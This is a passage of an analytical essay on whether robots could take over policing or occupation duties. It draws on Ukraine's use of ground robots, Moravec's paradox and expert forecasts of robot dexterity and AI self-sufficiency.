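Scott Patterson, a Marine veteran who runs a laundry-robot company, saw no point in a humanoid after he watched a video of the mortar demonstration. "You just make an auto turret," he told Focal News. *Przyszłość wojny właśnie dostała nogi. Armia USA wybrała robota-żołnierza do najgorszych misji* (Łysoń, 2026) argues more broadly that wheels are simpler than legs, tracks are tougher, drones can fly over stairs, and an army can put a gun on any of them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that the machines that have done well in the war in Ukraine are ones that armies can adapt quickly and build cheaply. Ukraine's ground robots were carrying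 out thousands of missions a month by January 2026, according to eWeek.

Complexity also makes a humanoid less reliable. Militarnyi notes that the MK-1 depends on about 20 motors. If each has a 99% chance of lasting through a mission and the robot needs all of them, the compounding formula gives it an 82% chance of completing the mission, compared with 98% for a tracked vehicle with two drive motors. Some motors matter less than others, since a humanoid might manage with a broken wrist but not with a broken knee.

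These objections are strong for any single job, but the best argument for a humanoid is that one machine might do many. Suppose a unit has six jobs that each take up 10% of the day. It needs six specialised machines, most of them idle at any given time, but only two humanoids if each is available 45% of the time. At $150,000 each, the two humanoids cost $300,000, so they are the better buy only if the specialised machines cost more than $50,000 each and the humanoids do every job as well. If all six jobs come at once, as they may in an assault, the unit needs as many humanoids as specialised machines.

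| Job | Simpler machine | What a humanoid could add |
|---|---|---|
| Fire a mortar | Automatic mortar or turret | Use of an existing mortar |
| Carry supplies | Tracked vehicle | Ladders and cluttered stairs |
| Scout a building | Robot dog or small drone | Closed doors, drawers and cupboards |
| Guard a gate | Cameras and a barrier | Checking papers and bags |
| Search and handcuff a prisoner | None in service | Two hands, if they become strong and skilled enough |

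Human shape therefore matters more for policing and occupation than for battle. An army can use a specialised machine to destroy a position, but a soldier at a checkpoint may inspect papers, open a car boot and restrain a driver within five minutes, which no turret can do. Today's humanoids cannot do all of these tasks either, and the Army did not require them to in its competition.

Much of this work also depends more on hands than on legs. *Meet 'Alex'* (Curry, 2026) reports that IHMC showed Alex without legs in April 2026 while it improved the robot's hands, perception and remote control. A wheeled robot with good arms could staff a checkpoint, and would need legs only to chase a driver up stairs.

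## Ground robots in the war in Ukraine

Armies that already need robots in battle have so far chosen wheeled and tracked machines over legged ones. Ukraine was the first country to use ground robots on a large scale, and its robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). At that pace, the monthly total doubles every four to five months.

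The numbers come from Ukraine's Defence Ministry. Units log each successful mission in the military's Delta software and earn points they can spend on equipment. The count leaves out failures, and units have a reason to log as many missions as they can. Even if the count is somewhat inflated, ground robots have served in the field on a far larger scale than any humanoid or robot dog.

### Supplies, stretchers, mines and guns

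Small aerial drones have made a strip about 20 miles wide along the front so deadly that soldiers call it the kill zone. Lorries can no longer cross it safely, so most robot missions are supply runs. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives the same January figure of 7,511 as a count of supply and evacuation missions alone, so combat and mine-laying must be either missing from the total or a very small part of it.

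A colonel in the Third Assault Brigade said robots carry 70% of his brigade's frontline supplies, according to the Lowy Institute. A lieutenant quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* put the share at 90% for the whole army. Robots also bring back the wounded and the dead. One TerMIT, a tracked robot, laid more than 1,500 anti-tank mines before Russian drones destroyed it, according to its maker.

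Combat missions are rarer but no longer exceptional. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings. Operators killed all five with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns, without any Ukrainian soldiers going near them.

Russia also uses ground robots, mainly to carry supplies. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, but its General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213 in late November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The larger figure may include robots that were only damaged, or count some robots twice because two crews claimed them.

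### Soldiers who surrendered to robots

In the summer of 2025, the Third Assault Brigade attacked a fortified Russian shelter in the Kharkiv region. *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution* (Melkozerova, 2026) reports the account of the operation's commander, Mykola Zinkevych. A ground robot packed with explosives blew up the entrance. When a second robot approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender. Operators used aerial drones to escort two prisoners to the nearest Ukrainian position. Infantry who had waited five kilometres away then occupied the shelter without firing a shot.

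The New York Times' *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same* adds that each robot carried 66 pounds of explosives and that an aerial drone first dropped a bomb to help clear the path. The attack is one of the better-documented cases because it is on video, but the details come from the unit that carried it out. Zinkevych did not say how many operators were involved.

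President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that uncrewed machines had captured an enemy position by themselves for the first time, but he did not name the operation. Melkozerova identifies it as the Kharkiv surrender, while 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests a different assault in December 2025, which involved 50 aerial drones. The soldiers who went in to secure the position after that assault found bodies rather than prisoners. In both cases, people had to occupy the ground afterwards.

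In the other well-known surrender, near Lyman in January 2026, three Russian soldiers gave themselves up to a Droid TW-7.62, a remotely operated vehicle with a machine gun, according to Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*. The account comes from the robot's maker, DevDroid, which released a video but did not describe the crew or any drones overhead. UNITED24 Media says that in several such cases, drone operators watched surrendering soldiers and directed them towards Ukrainian lines until ground troops could take them into custody.

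A robot can also transport a prisoner who cooperates. ArmyInform's *The Prisoner Even Thanks Us* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units used one to carry a captured Russian to the rear. But a machine cannot protect prisoners. ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners* (2026) reports that four Russians left a dugout on orders from an aerial drone's loudspeaker, but a Russian drone attacked them on the way and only two survived.

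None of these robots restrained anyone. Like the bomb-disposal robot in Dallas, they could do little except threaten people with death, and the soldiers surrendered because they expected to die within minutes otherwise. *Why Ukraine Remains the World’s Most Innovative War Machine* quotes the 21-year-old operator of one ground robot, who said he understood their decision because "a small vehicle pulls up to them and there's a bunch of explosives". The operator's comrades then put the prisoners face down on the ground and took them away.

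### The robot that held a position for 45 days

NC-13, the Third Assault Brigade's ground robot company, says that one robot held part of the front for 45 days in 2025. The robot, a Droid TW 12.7, is a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun and costs $26,000 to $29,000. According to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), aerial drones watched the area continuously and reported any movement. Once they confirmed a threat, the robot's operator opened fire from a distance.

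Zinkevych said in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off* that the robot moved between several positions when local commanders asked for it. Every two days it left for about four hours so that a crew sheltering four kilometres behind the front could recharge it, reload it and clean the gun. Extra batteries later cut each absence to two hours.

If the robot was away for four hours in every 48, it was available about 92% of the time. If it was away for two, it was available about 96% of the time. Both figures are far higher than the 33% to 60% estimated for a Unitree G1 humanoid, mainly because a parked vehicle uses little energy and produces little heat. Still, four-hour stops would add up to almost four of the 45 days. The robot's gun holds only 300 rounds, which would last about 36 seconds at 500 rounds a minute.

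The accounts of this operation all trace back to the unit, its parent corps or the manufacturer. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* cites an interview that the company commander gave to DevDroid, and ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) cites a video from the corps. A spokesperson placed the operation in the summer, but Business Insider dates it to December. The spokesperson also put the operator ten kilometres away, while Washington Monthly puts the operators about four kilometres behind the line. The core of the story is plausible, but its sources all have an interest in it, and NC-13 benefits from the publicity because it raises money from the public for its robots.

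It also seems to be an exception. The Star's *The killer robots are coming* (2026) reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them, after which soldiers have to hold a captured trench or at least change the batteries. In CNN's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, compares using ground robots to hold territory with using tanks without infantry.

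### How jamming breaks the control link

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that the operator is using. The robot can follow commands only if the operator's signal is strong enough to stand out, and over open ground the ratio of the two is roughly

*S*/*J* = (*P*ₒ/*P*ⱼ) × (*d*ⱼ/*d*ₒ)²

where *P*ₒ and *P*ⱼ are the power of the operator's transmitter and the jammer, and *d*ₒ and *d*ⱼ are their distances from the robot. If both transmit with equal power, but the operator is four kilometres away and the jammer only one, the noise is 16 times as strong as the commands. An attacking robot drives towards the enemy's jammers and away from its own operator, so its link gets worse as it nears the target.

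Hills, trees and buildings weaken the link further because the robot's antenna is close to the ground. Inside Unmanned Systems' *War of the Robots* calls the short range of their control links the Achilles heel of ground robots. Ukrainian crews and engineers have several ways round the problem, each with its own weakness:

| Solution | What it fixes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite link | Removes the distance limit; the signal comes from above, where jammers on the ground have less effect | Roofs and thick trees block it; the satellite company can cut it off |
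| Relay on an aerial drone | Passes signals over hills and shortens the last stretch | The enemy can shoot down the relay, and it has to land to recharge |
| Fibre-optic cable | Carries commands without radio, so a jammer has no effect | The cable can snag or break, and its length limits the range |
| Onboard autonomy | Lets the robot keep driving when the link fails | Rough ground confuses the software, and nobody can approve a shot |

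Many robots now use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. A technician at NC-13 told Washington Monthly that with Starlink he could operate a robot at the Ukrainian front from New York. Crews still carry backup radios and use airborne relays because satellite links also fail, according to the Lowy Institute. Starlink would make a ruler's robot police dependent on a foreign company that could disconnect them.

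Autonomy would be the most complete solution to the problem, but it is the least mature. DevDroid says its robot can plot its own course, though Business Insider notes that it's unclear how much the machine can do by itself in battle. Ukraine also leaves the decision to fire to people. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that children and elderly people still live in areas where the army fights, and that Ukrainians oppose letting robots decide whom to kill.

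### Mud, mines and small drones

In the summer of 2026, Tamar Jacoby of the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, watched an NC-13 mission from its operations room. Her account in Washington Monthly (2026) describes the obstacles that ground robots face even with a good link. Three explosive robots, each about three feet long, set out around midnight to destroy a Russian bunker. They moved at a fast walking pace, and their operators had to steer round puddles, an abandoned vehicle, suspected mines and enemy drones waiting on the ground. Mud, snow, craters and discarded fibre-optic cable from aerial drones also stop robots.

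After five hours, when the robots were a few kilometres from the bunker, a Russian aerial drone hit two of them, and the explosion destroyed the third. The hub's commander was unconcerned because he had lost only machines.

NC-13 says that 75% of its robots reach their targets and complete their missions. If a supply robot succeeds with probability *s* on each trip, and every failure destroys it, the average number of trips it completes is

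*s* / (1 − *s*)

which is three at a success rate of 75%. One Ukrainian officer told a different story, that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. At that rate the average is only a quarter of a trip. Some routes must be much safer than either figure suggests, since one soldier said his unit's TerMIT made 18 trips in a month, spending 88.5 hours on the move. At 75% per trip, a robot would have less than a 1% chance of surviving that many.

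Procurement figures give a rough estimate of how many missions a robot survives. Ukrainian robots completed about 66,000 missions in the first half of 2026, and the Defence Ministry planned to order 25,000 new robots in the same period. If the new robots had only replaced lost ones, each would have lasted fewer than three missions on average. The true average is probably higher because the army was also expanding its fleet, but ground robots at the front are still used up quickly, more like ammunition than vehicles.

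The mission that Jacoby watched took five people to control three robots: three operators, a commander and a navigator. At that ratio, a thousand robots would need almost 1,700 people at any moment and 5,000 over three shifts, not counting mechanics or aerial drone crews. Operating a ground robot also takes more training than flying a drone, according to a Ukrainian official. The war has so far produced little evidence that a ruler could rely on one loyal supervisor for every ten robots. Operators would be easier to recruit than infantry, however, because the job is open to people who could not serve as infantry, such as the double amputee who was one of the three operators that night.

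### Fedorov's "Army of Robots"

At a technology conference in Lviv in September, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister from January to July 2026, called for a "new Manhattan Project" to put humanoid-like robots at the front within six months and carry out an assault without infantry within a year (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*). He illustrated the plan with an AI-generated film of humanoid and crab-like machines. The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* describes the six-month aim as having a humanoid kill a Russian soldier.

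Fedorov told Forbes Ukraine that a humanoid could begin by launching drones, reloading a machine gun or changing sensor batteries, according to the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. These jobs make sense because today's armed robots still depend on people for reloading and fresh batteries. A humanoid that could do this work reliably might have kept the Droid TW 12.7 at its post without a service crew. Fedorov expects each humanoid to cost $40,000 to $70,000 at first, and $10,000 to $20,000 in mass production.

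Fedorov said around the start of October that a first prototype could be ready in a month, but by early December nobody appeared to have shown one in public. He no longer runs the ministry that buys Ukraine's weapons. The Ukrainian military has launched a design competition for robots, according to Noone. eWeek reported in March that Foundation had sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine for testing, but Focal News has since disputed this.

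Defense Express, in *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, cites Russian reports from early November that Ukraine had sent 28 armed ground robots against positions near Lyman, some carrying grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons or explosives. No soldiers accompanied them, and Russian drones defeated the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, argues that the loss hardly matters, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of robots and the next 28 might get through.

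Fedorov's second goal therefore seems more realistic than his first. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, doubts that humanoids will be useful in battle soon. He makes the usual case for wheels and tracks, and also points to power supply, communications and jamming, which limit every kind of robot at the front. Even NC-13's deputy commander told Jacoby that armies would always need infantry because machines cannot assess a battlefield as a soldier can.

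### From a trench to a town

The operator of a robot guarding an emptied trench can easily decide whether to fire, because almost everyone who approaches is an enemy soldier. In an occupied town, perhaps one passer-by in a thousand is an armed opponent, so an operator who fired at everyone would kill about 999 residents for each opponent.

An occupier would also have some advantages over an army at the front. Residents without weapons have no explosive drones, and he would control the roads and the radio masts. His robots would probably last much longer than Ukraine's. The difficulty is that Ukraine's robots do only part of an occupying soldier's job:

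| Task | At the Ukrainian front | What an occupied town adds |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and report | Aerial drones do most of it | Watching people indoors |
| Instruct | Trapped soldiers obey a loudspeaker or a bomb | People who expect to survive if they refuse |
| Pursue | Drones chase people to kill them | Catching someone alive |
| Enter and search buildings | Robots blow open the entrance, then soldiers go in | Stairs, locked doors and families |
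| Search and restrain a person | Soldiers do it | The same work, many times a day |
| Contain a crowd | No known example | Pushing people back without killing them |
| Hold a post | A robot does it, with drones and a service crew | Checking papers, bags and cars |

Ukraine has used ground robots to attack buildings, but it still needs soldiers to clear them. In January 2026, a kamikaze ground robot carried 12 anti-tank mines towards Russian troops sheltering in a building. This method is useless for a house search, because the occupier wants the weapons and documents inside and may not want to kill the family. The Lowy Institute lists clearing urban buildings among the jobs for which Ukraine still needs soldiers. Militarnyi reports that when Russian infiltrators got into the town of Lyman, also in January, Ukrainian officers went in themselves, with drones helping to coordinate the attack,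 and took prisoners after a firefight.

Robots could still reduce the number of soldiers an occupation needs. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, thinks units that use robots well could manage with up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and perhaps 80% fewer one day. But those reductions would come from having robots carry supplies and watch empty ground, which take up much of a soldier's time at the front but less in a town.

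### What unarmed people could do

Unarmed residents have rarely faced military ground robots, so the best evidence of how they would respond comes from civilian machines. In 2017, people camping near a San Francisco animal charity put a tarpaulin over its hired Knightscope robot, knocked the robot over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. In 2023, activists in the same city immobilised robot taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. These methods cost almost nothing and need no technical knowledge.

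Some ways of stopping other robots would also work on military ones. If someone covers a robot's cameras with a blanket, its operator can't steer or aim, although an aerial drone could still show him who did it. Blocking the robot's path may be even easier. Ukrainian engineers are having to consider building wider, smoother trenches so that their own robots can get through, and streets have obstacles such as parked cars, kerbs and stairs. Residents could also string discarded cable across a road at wheel height.

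Tipping over a tracked vehicle takes more effort because it is low and wide. People have to raise about half its weight to lift one side, so a 500-kilogram robot would take five people lifting 50 kilograms each. Two people could probably turn over one of NC-13's small explosive robots, if they were willing to touch it.

All of this assumes that the occupier limits its use of force. An operator willing to fire would stop most people before they got close enough to throw a blanket, and residents know that. In March 2022, people in the Ukrainian town of Enerhodar blocked the road with lorries, tyres and their bodies, and held up a Russian column for a time before the troops forced their way in. Such a blockade works only while drivers are reluctant to run people over, and a driver watching them on a screen from 50 kilometres away might be less reluctant.

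## Moravec's paradox and the forecasts

Ukraine's robots can guard an emptied trench, but none of them could search a flat or handcuff anyone in it. These skills look simple to people, which is one reason why forecasts of when robots will have them differ by decades. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This is now called Moravec's paradox. If it still holds, a ruler could have software that plans a police operation long before he has robots that can carry it out.

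### Evolution, data or slow trials

Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but he thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has made people so good at the older skills that they do not notice the difficulty, while arithmetic feels hard because human brains are bad at it.

He also tried to calculate how much computing power a robot would need. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, started from the retina, which detects edges and movement about 10 million times a second. Each detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions, and the whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue:

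10⁷ × 100 × 75,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec expected robots to match animals and then people as computers approached the processing power of a human brain. He wrote that if he was wrong, robots would still lack some skills after computers reached that level. Computers have now reached it. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that a brain has about as much processing power as one H100, a common AI chip. Robots still cannot use their hands as well as a child can, so they must lack something besides computing power.

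Erdil also explains the paradox by evolution, but argues that genes store the design of a brain that learns certain skills quickly, rather than the skills themselves. He calculates that describing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times the roughly 400 megabytes in the human genome. Genes therefore cannot store the skill of opening a door. Evolution had the most time and reason to improve the brain's design for learning skills that were both ancient and vital to survival.

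A rival explanation is that robots have too little data to learn from. Language models learned from text that people had already written. According to The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that one person would need about 100,000 years to read it all. Robots have no comparable supply because, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out, a record of what a robot sensed, what it did and what happened next does not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator.

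If robots also need 100,000 years of recordings, or 876 million hours, a thousand people steering robots for 2,000 hours a year each would take 438 years to produce them. The 38,000 humanoids that AgiBot and Unitree had built by September 2026 could do it in about eight years if each worked eight hours a day. Goldberg thinks robots will need even more data than language models did, but the time needed to collect it would still depend heavily on the number of robots at work.

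The third explanation is that robots learn from trials that are slow and can break things. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) notes that a robot must act continuously on noisy and incomplete information, and cannot reset the world after a mistake. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds or minutes, and a company can run thousands of checks at once. A robot that needs 30 seconds for each attempt at a door can make at most 2,880 attempts a day.

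These explanations lead to different expectations about how fast the gap will close:

| Explanation | Expected progress | Fit with the record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution refined the old skills | Slow, with the oldest skills last | Poor: seeing and walking improved before handwork |
| Too little data | As fast as useful recordings accumulate | Good, though children need far less data |
| Slow, breakable trials | Fast where simulation is accurate, slow where contact matters | Good |

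### Theorems and unfamiliar doors

In 2026, AI has proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Robots have made less progress with doors. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for Epoch AI, found that robots had opened doors in research settings, but found only limited signs that they could do so in unfamiliar buildings. IHMC's humanoid has since become much faster at getting through doors, but no published test appears to show a robot doing so reliably with a large number of unfamiliar doors.

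All three explanations predict this contrast. Mathematics is a recent skill, people have written a great deal of it down, and computers can check it with little computation. Other skills are more helpful for choosing between the explanations. Vision is hundreds of millions of years old, yet computers became good at recognising objects within a few years of 2012, once researchers had suitable chips and large collections of labelled photographs. Walking on four legs is far older than using tools, but robot dogs climb stairs better than any robot uses a screwdriver. Goldberg attributes the difference to simulation, which works well for running and backflips but has not worked for handling objects.

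The data explanation also has a gap. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out that a child can open drawers and catch a flying toy after only seven years of experience, about 1/14,000 of Goldberg's figure. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made nearly the opposite point, calculating that by the age of four a child has taken in 50 times as much data as the largest language models, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*.

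Both can be right, because a few years of eyesight contain few hours but a huge number of bytes. Robots can also collect bytes quickly, since their sensors produce up to a terabyte a day. The main shortage is of recordings of actions going wrong. *Teach and Grow* lists near collisions, unstable grasps and the situations that follow earlier mistakes as the most valuable data and the least likely to appear in successful demonstrations. The shortage is worse for an enforcer's work, because hardly anyone has recorded robots physically struggling with people.

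Children probably need less data because, as Erdil argues, they inherit a better way of learning. If so, the gap could close slowly as companies gather more recordings, or it could close suddenly if researchers find a learning method that needs fewer of them. Recent claims of robots learning a task from one demonstration may be an early sign of such a method.

### Does the paradox predict anything?

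The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox has no predictive value. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it and that it mainly reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting. Researchers do not discuss tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

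Ignoring tasks in this way can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for computers. How hard a task is for people then doesn't predict how hard it is for computers. But if researchers ignore the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both because they find them dull, every remaining task fits the paradox.

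Another complaint is that the paradox has changed its meaning. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a forum post, distinguishes the original claim, that reasoning takes little computation and movement takes a great deal, from the modern one, that whatever people find hard is easy for computers. The original claim now looks wrong, because the AI systems that prove theorems run in data centres, while the network that moves a humanoid up stairs runs on a small computer inside the robot.

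Narayanan's criticism works well against the paradox as a law about all tasks, but less well against the narrower claim that robots will master handwork later than software masters mathematics. Erdil made that prediction in December 2024, when it could still have proved wrong. He expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and much of programming before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons, and so far that order has held. The seven enforcement tasks also come from what police and guards do, not from what researchers find interesting, and robots are still much better at observing than at restraining.

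The paradox is therefore best read as describing where data and quick feedback have been available. Narayanan warns that people who treat robotics as inherently hard take "false comfort" from the paradox, because a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in computer vision.

He is less worried about what would follow, because new technology usually spreads slowly. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. But police robots could spread faster, because one ruler can order a whole force to adopt them, while the switch to electric power required thousands of factory owners to each decide to rebuild.

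### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Asterisk magazine's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is the most detailed recent debate about timing, but it concerns a much larger goal than policing or guard duty. In it, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI discuss when AI could sustain itself without people. If everyone died of a plague, AI systems would have to run the power stations, mine quartz, make chips, repair their robots and keep increasing their numbers.

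Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

The forecasters disagree mainly about what is holding humanoids back. Cotra suspects that software limits them more than hardware does, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, better software would make many existing robots useful at once. She also expects companies to train AI on valuable physical work such as making chips, and AI to get better at figuring out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

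Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days. If someone built a robot with all of a person's abilities, he would still expect it to take another 10 to 20 years before there were 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable ones. His caution comes partly from Starship, a company whose delivery robots drive along pavements at four miles an hour. Six years ago the robots worked well enough for him to write that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

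Enforcement is a far smaller goal than self-sufficiency. A ruler would still have miners, chip factories and mechanics, and might need 100,000 robots instead of a billion. This removes most of Lee's objection about numbers and part of his objection about repairs. Lee himself says that if only a thousand humanoids were needed, their owner could use ones that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them.

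Enforcement is harder than mining in one respect, because people can fight back. Lee also expects robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. In police work, the part left to people could include most arrests.

Cotra says she would move her date for the robot route later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would bring forward the expected date of self-sufficiency, even if their hands were poor. Humanoid shipments and scores for robot handwork have both risen quickly in 2026, which supports Cotra's forecast on those measures. But Lee also wants to see robots become cheaper to repair, and makers have published almost nothing about repair costs.

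### Other forecasts

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told journalists in March 2025 that useful humanoids were "a few-years-away problem". Six months later, Rodney Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Goldberg said that humanoids would still not be performing surgery or serving as butlers in ten years.

The forecasters all have a commercial interest in robots. Huang's company, Nvidia, makes computers for them, Brooks has a company that builds wheeled warehouse robots, and Goldberg is chief scientist of a company whose robots sort parcels. Their reasons are more informative than their dates. Huang is optimistic because he hopes the methods behind chatbots will also work for robots. Brooks thinks those methods will not work without data about touch, and he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids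 to replace people at manual work within decades. He expects there to be plenty of robots that people call humanoids in 15 years, but thinks they will look like neither today's machines nor people.

Some of Goldberg's examples are out of date. In *Marketing's Paradox*, published by the robotics trade association A3, he listed peeling an orange among the subtle tasks that robots found very hard. Physical Intelligence's robots soon peeled one, although they used a tool. This does not refute his main forecast, which is about robots that people can rely on, but it suggests that sceptics can underestimate how soon a first demonstration will come.

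Moravec made the opposite mistake. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale project could build a computer as powerful as a brain in about ten years. By 2004 he expected a $1,000 personal computer to match a brain by about 2030. He also forecast that robots would be dusting and taking out the rubbish by 2010, but the most capable robot in a typical home is still a vacuum cleaner. His forecasts of computing power have held up better.

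Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has questions closer to an enforcer's work:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, around 1999 | Robot with a person's intellectual abilities | By 2040 |
| Huang, March 2025 | Useful general-purpose humanoids | A few years |
| Brooks, September 2025 | Profitable humanoids with minimal dexterity | More than ten years |
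| Goldberg, 2025 | Humanoid surgeons and butlers | Not within ten years |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years |
| Metaculus | Robots build a personal computer by themselves | August 2030 |
| Metaculus | Robots build a small house by themselves | August 2032 |
| Metaculus | An army deploys 5,000 quadrupeds in a conflict zone | 50% before 2031 |
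| Metaculus | Russia or Ukraine deploys a million ground robots in one year | 25% before 2031 |

Only 19 people had answered Metaculus's question about the computer, and 16 had answered the one about the house, so a few new forecasts could move these dates a lot. The question about quadrupeds had 85 forecasters. On another Metaculus question, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% in an earlier estimate (Metaculus, 2024).

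None of these questions is about when a robot could restrain someone who resists. Building a house requires strength, planning and skilled hands, so a robot that could do it would have many of the abilities needed for a search. But building materials don't move on their own or fight back, as a person might. The military questions are about deployment, which can come well before ability, as Mykhailo Fedorov's six-month deadline for a humanoid at the front illustrates.

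### Would automated AI research speed up robots?

Many of the forecasts with shorter timelines assume that AI will soon do AI research itself. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) describes a widespread belief in San Francisco's AI scene that broadly capable robots will soon follow broadly capable AI and then build more of themselves.

Better AI would help, because robots often fail through poor judgement. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested robot models on tasks that need both reasoning and movement. In one task, the robot had to pick up an object by a particular part, and the success rate roughly doubled when the researchers accepted a grip on any part. Many of the failures therefore came from robots that could lift the object but held it in the wrong place. Automated researchers could also write more accurate simulators and find ways for robots to learn from fewer recordings.

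Field testing is harder to hurry. If a robot needs *R* years of research and *F* years of field testing, and AI makes the research *s* times faster, the total time is

*T* = *R*/*s* + *F*

If development takes five years of research and five years of other work, a tenfold speed-up in research cuts the total from 10 years to 5.5, and even instant research would cut it only to five.

Self-driving cars show how long *F* can be. In 1995, by Moravec's account, a vehicle called Navlab V drove itself for more than 95% of a trip across the United States. In 2015, Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence. A year later, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years.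 None of this happened on time. Waymo now operates in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car, according to Understanding AI.

The last errors take longest to fix because they are rare. If a robot fails once in 10,000 attempts, its makers must watch about 10,000 attempts to see one failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that, they need about 30,000 attempts without a failure (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

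A fleet of a thousand robots, each making ten attempts a day, would finish this in three days. But adding robots does not make wear appear any sooner. If a cable works loose after 2,000 hours, a robot running 20 hours a day takes 100 days to develop the fault, and its makers need another 100 to find out whether the repair lasts. They can speed up some of this testing with machines that bend a part thousands of times an hour, but only if they already know which part to bend.

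The strongest reply is that self-driving cars may be a misleading precedent. Waymo had to satisfy regulators and passengers before it could expand, while a ruler could put unfinished robots on city streets and test them there. The AI of 2015 also encoded very little information about the world beyond the road. A newer model may still be able to handle a sofa pushed against a door even if its training data included no such case, so its makers might need to find and fix fewer odd cases one by one.

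Manufacturing would probably not delay a single ruler for long. Denain and Rivière estimate that China could build a new robot factory in six to nine months if demand were high enough. The current supply of precision gears, the scarcest parts, would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, five times what a force of 100,000 would need. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion. They do not model superintelligent AI directing it or robots building robots, either of which could speed it up.

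Automated research would therefore probably shorten the wait for a robot that can sometimes handcuff a struggling person by more than it shortens the wait for one that can do so reliably. How much this matters depends on how reliable a ruler needs his robots to be.

### Does coercion tolerate more errors?

Moravec recalled that customers routinely rejected mobile robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, rolled over someone's foot or fell down the stairs. These customers wanted at least six months without trouble. A ruler who does not mind injuries could accept much less reliable robots.

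Suppose a success is worth *B* to the robot's owner, an error costs him *C*, and the robot succeeds with probability *p*. Using it pays if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

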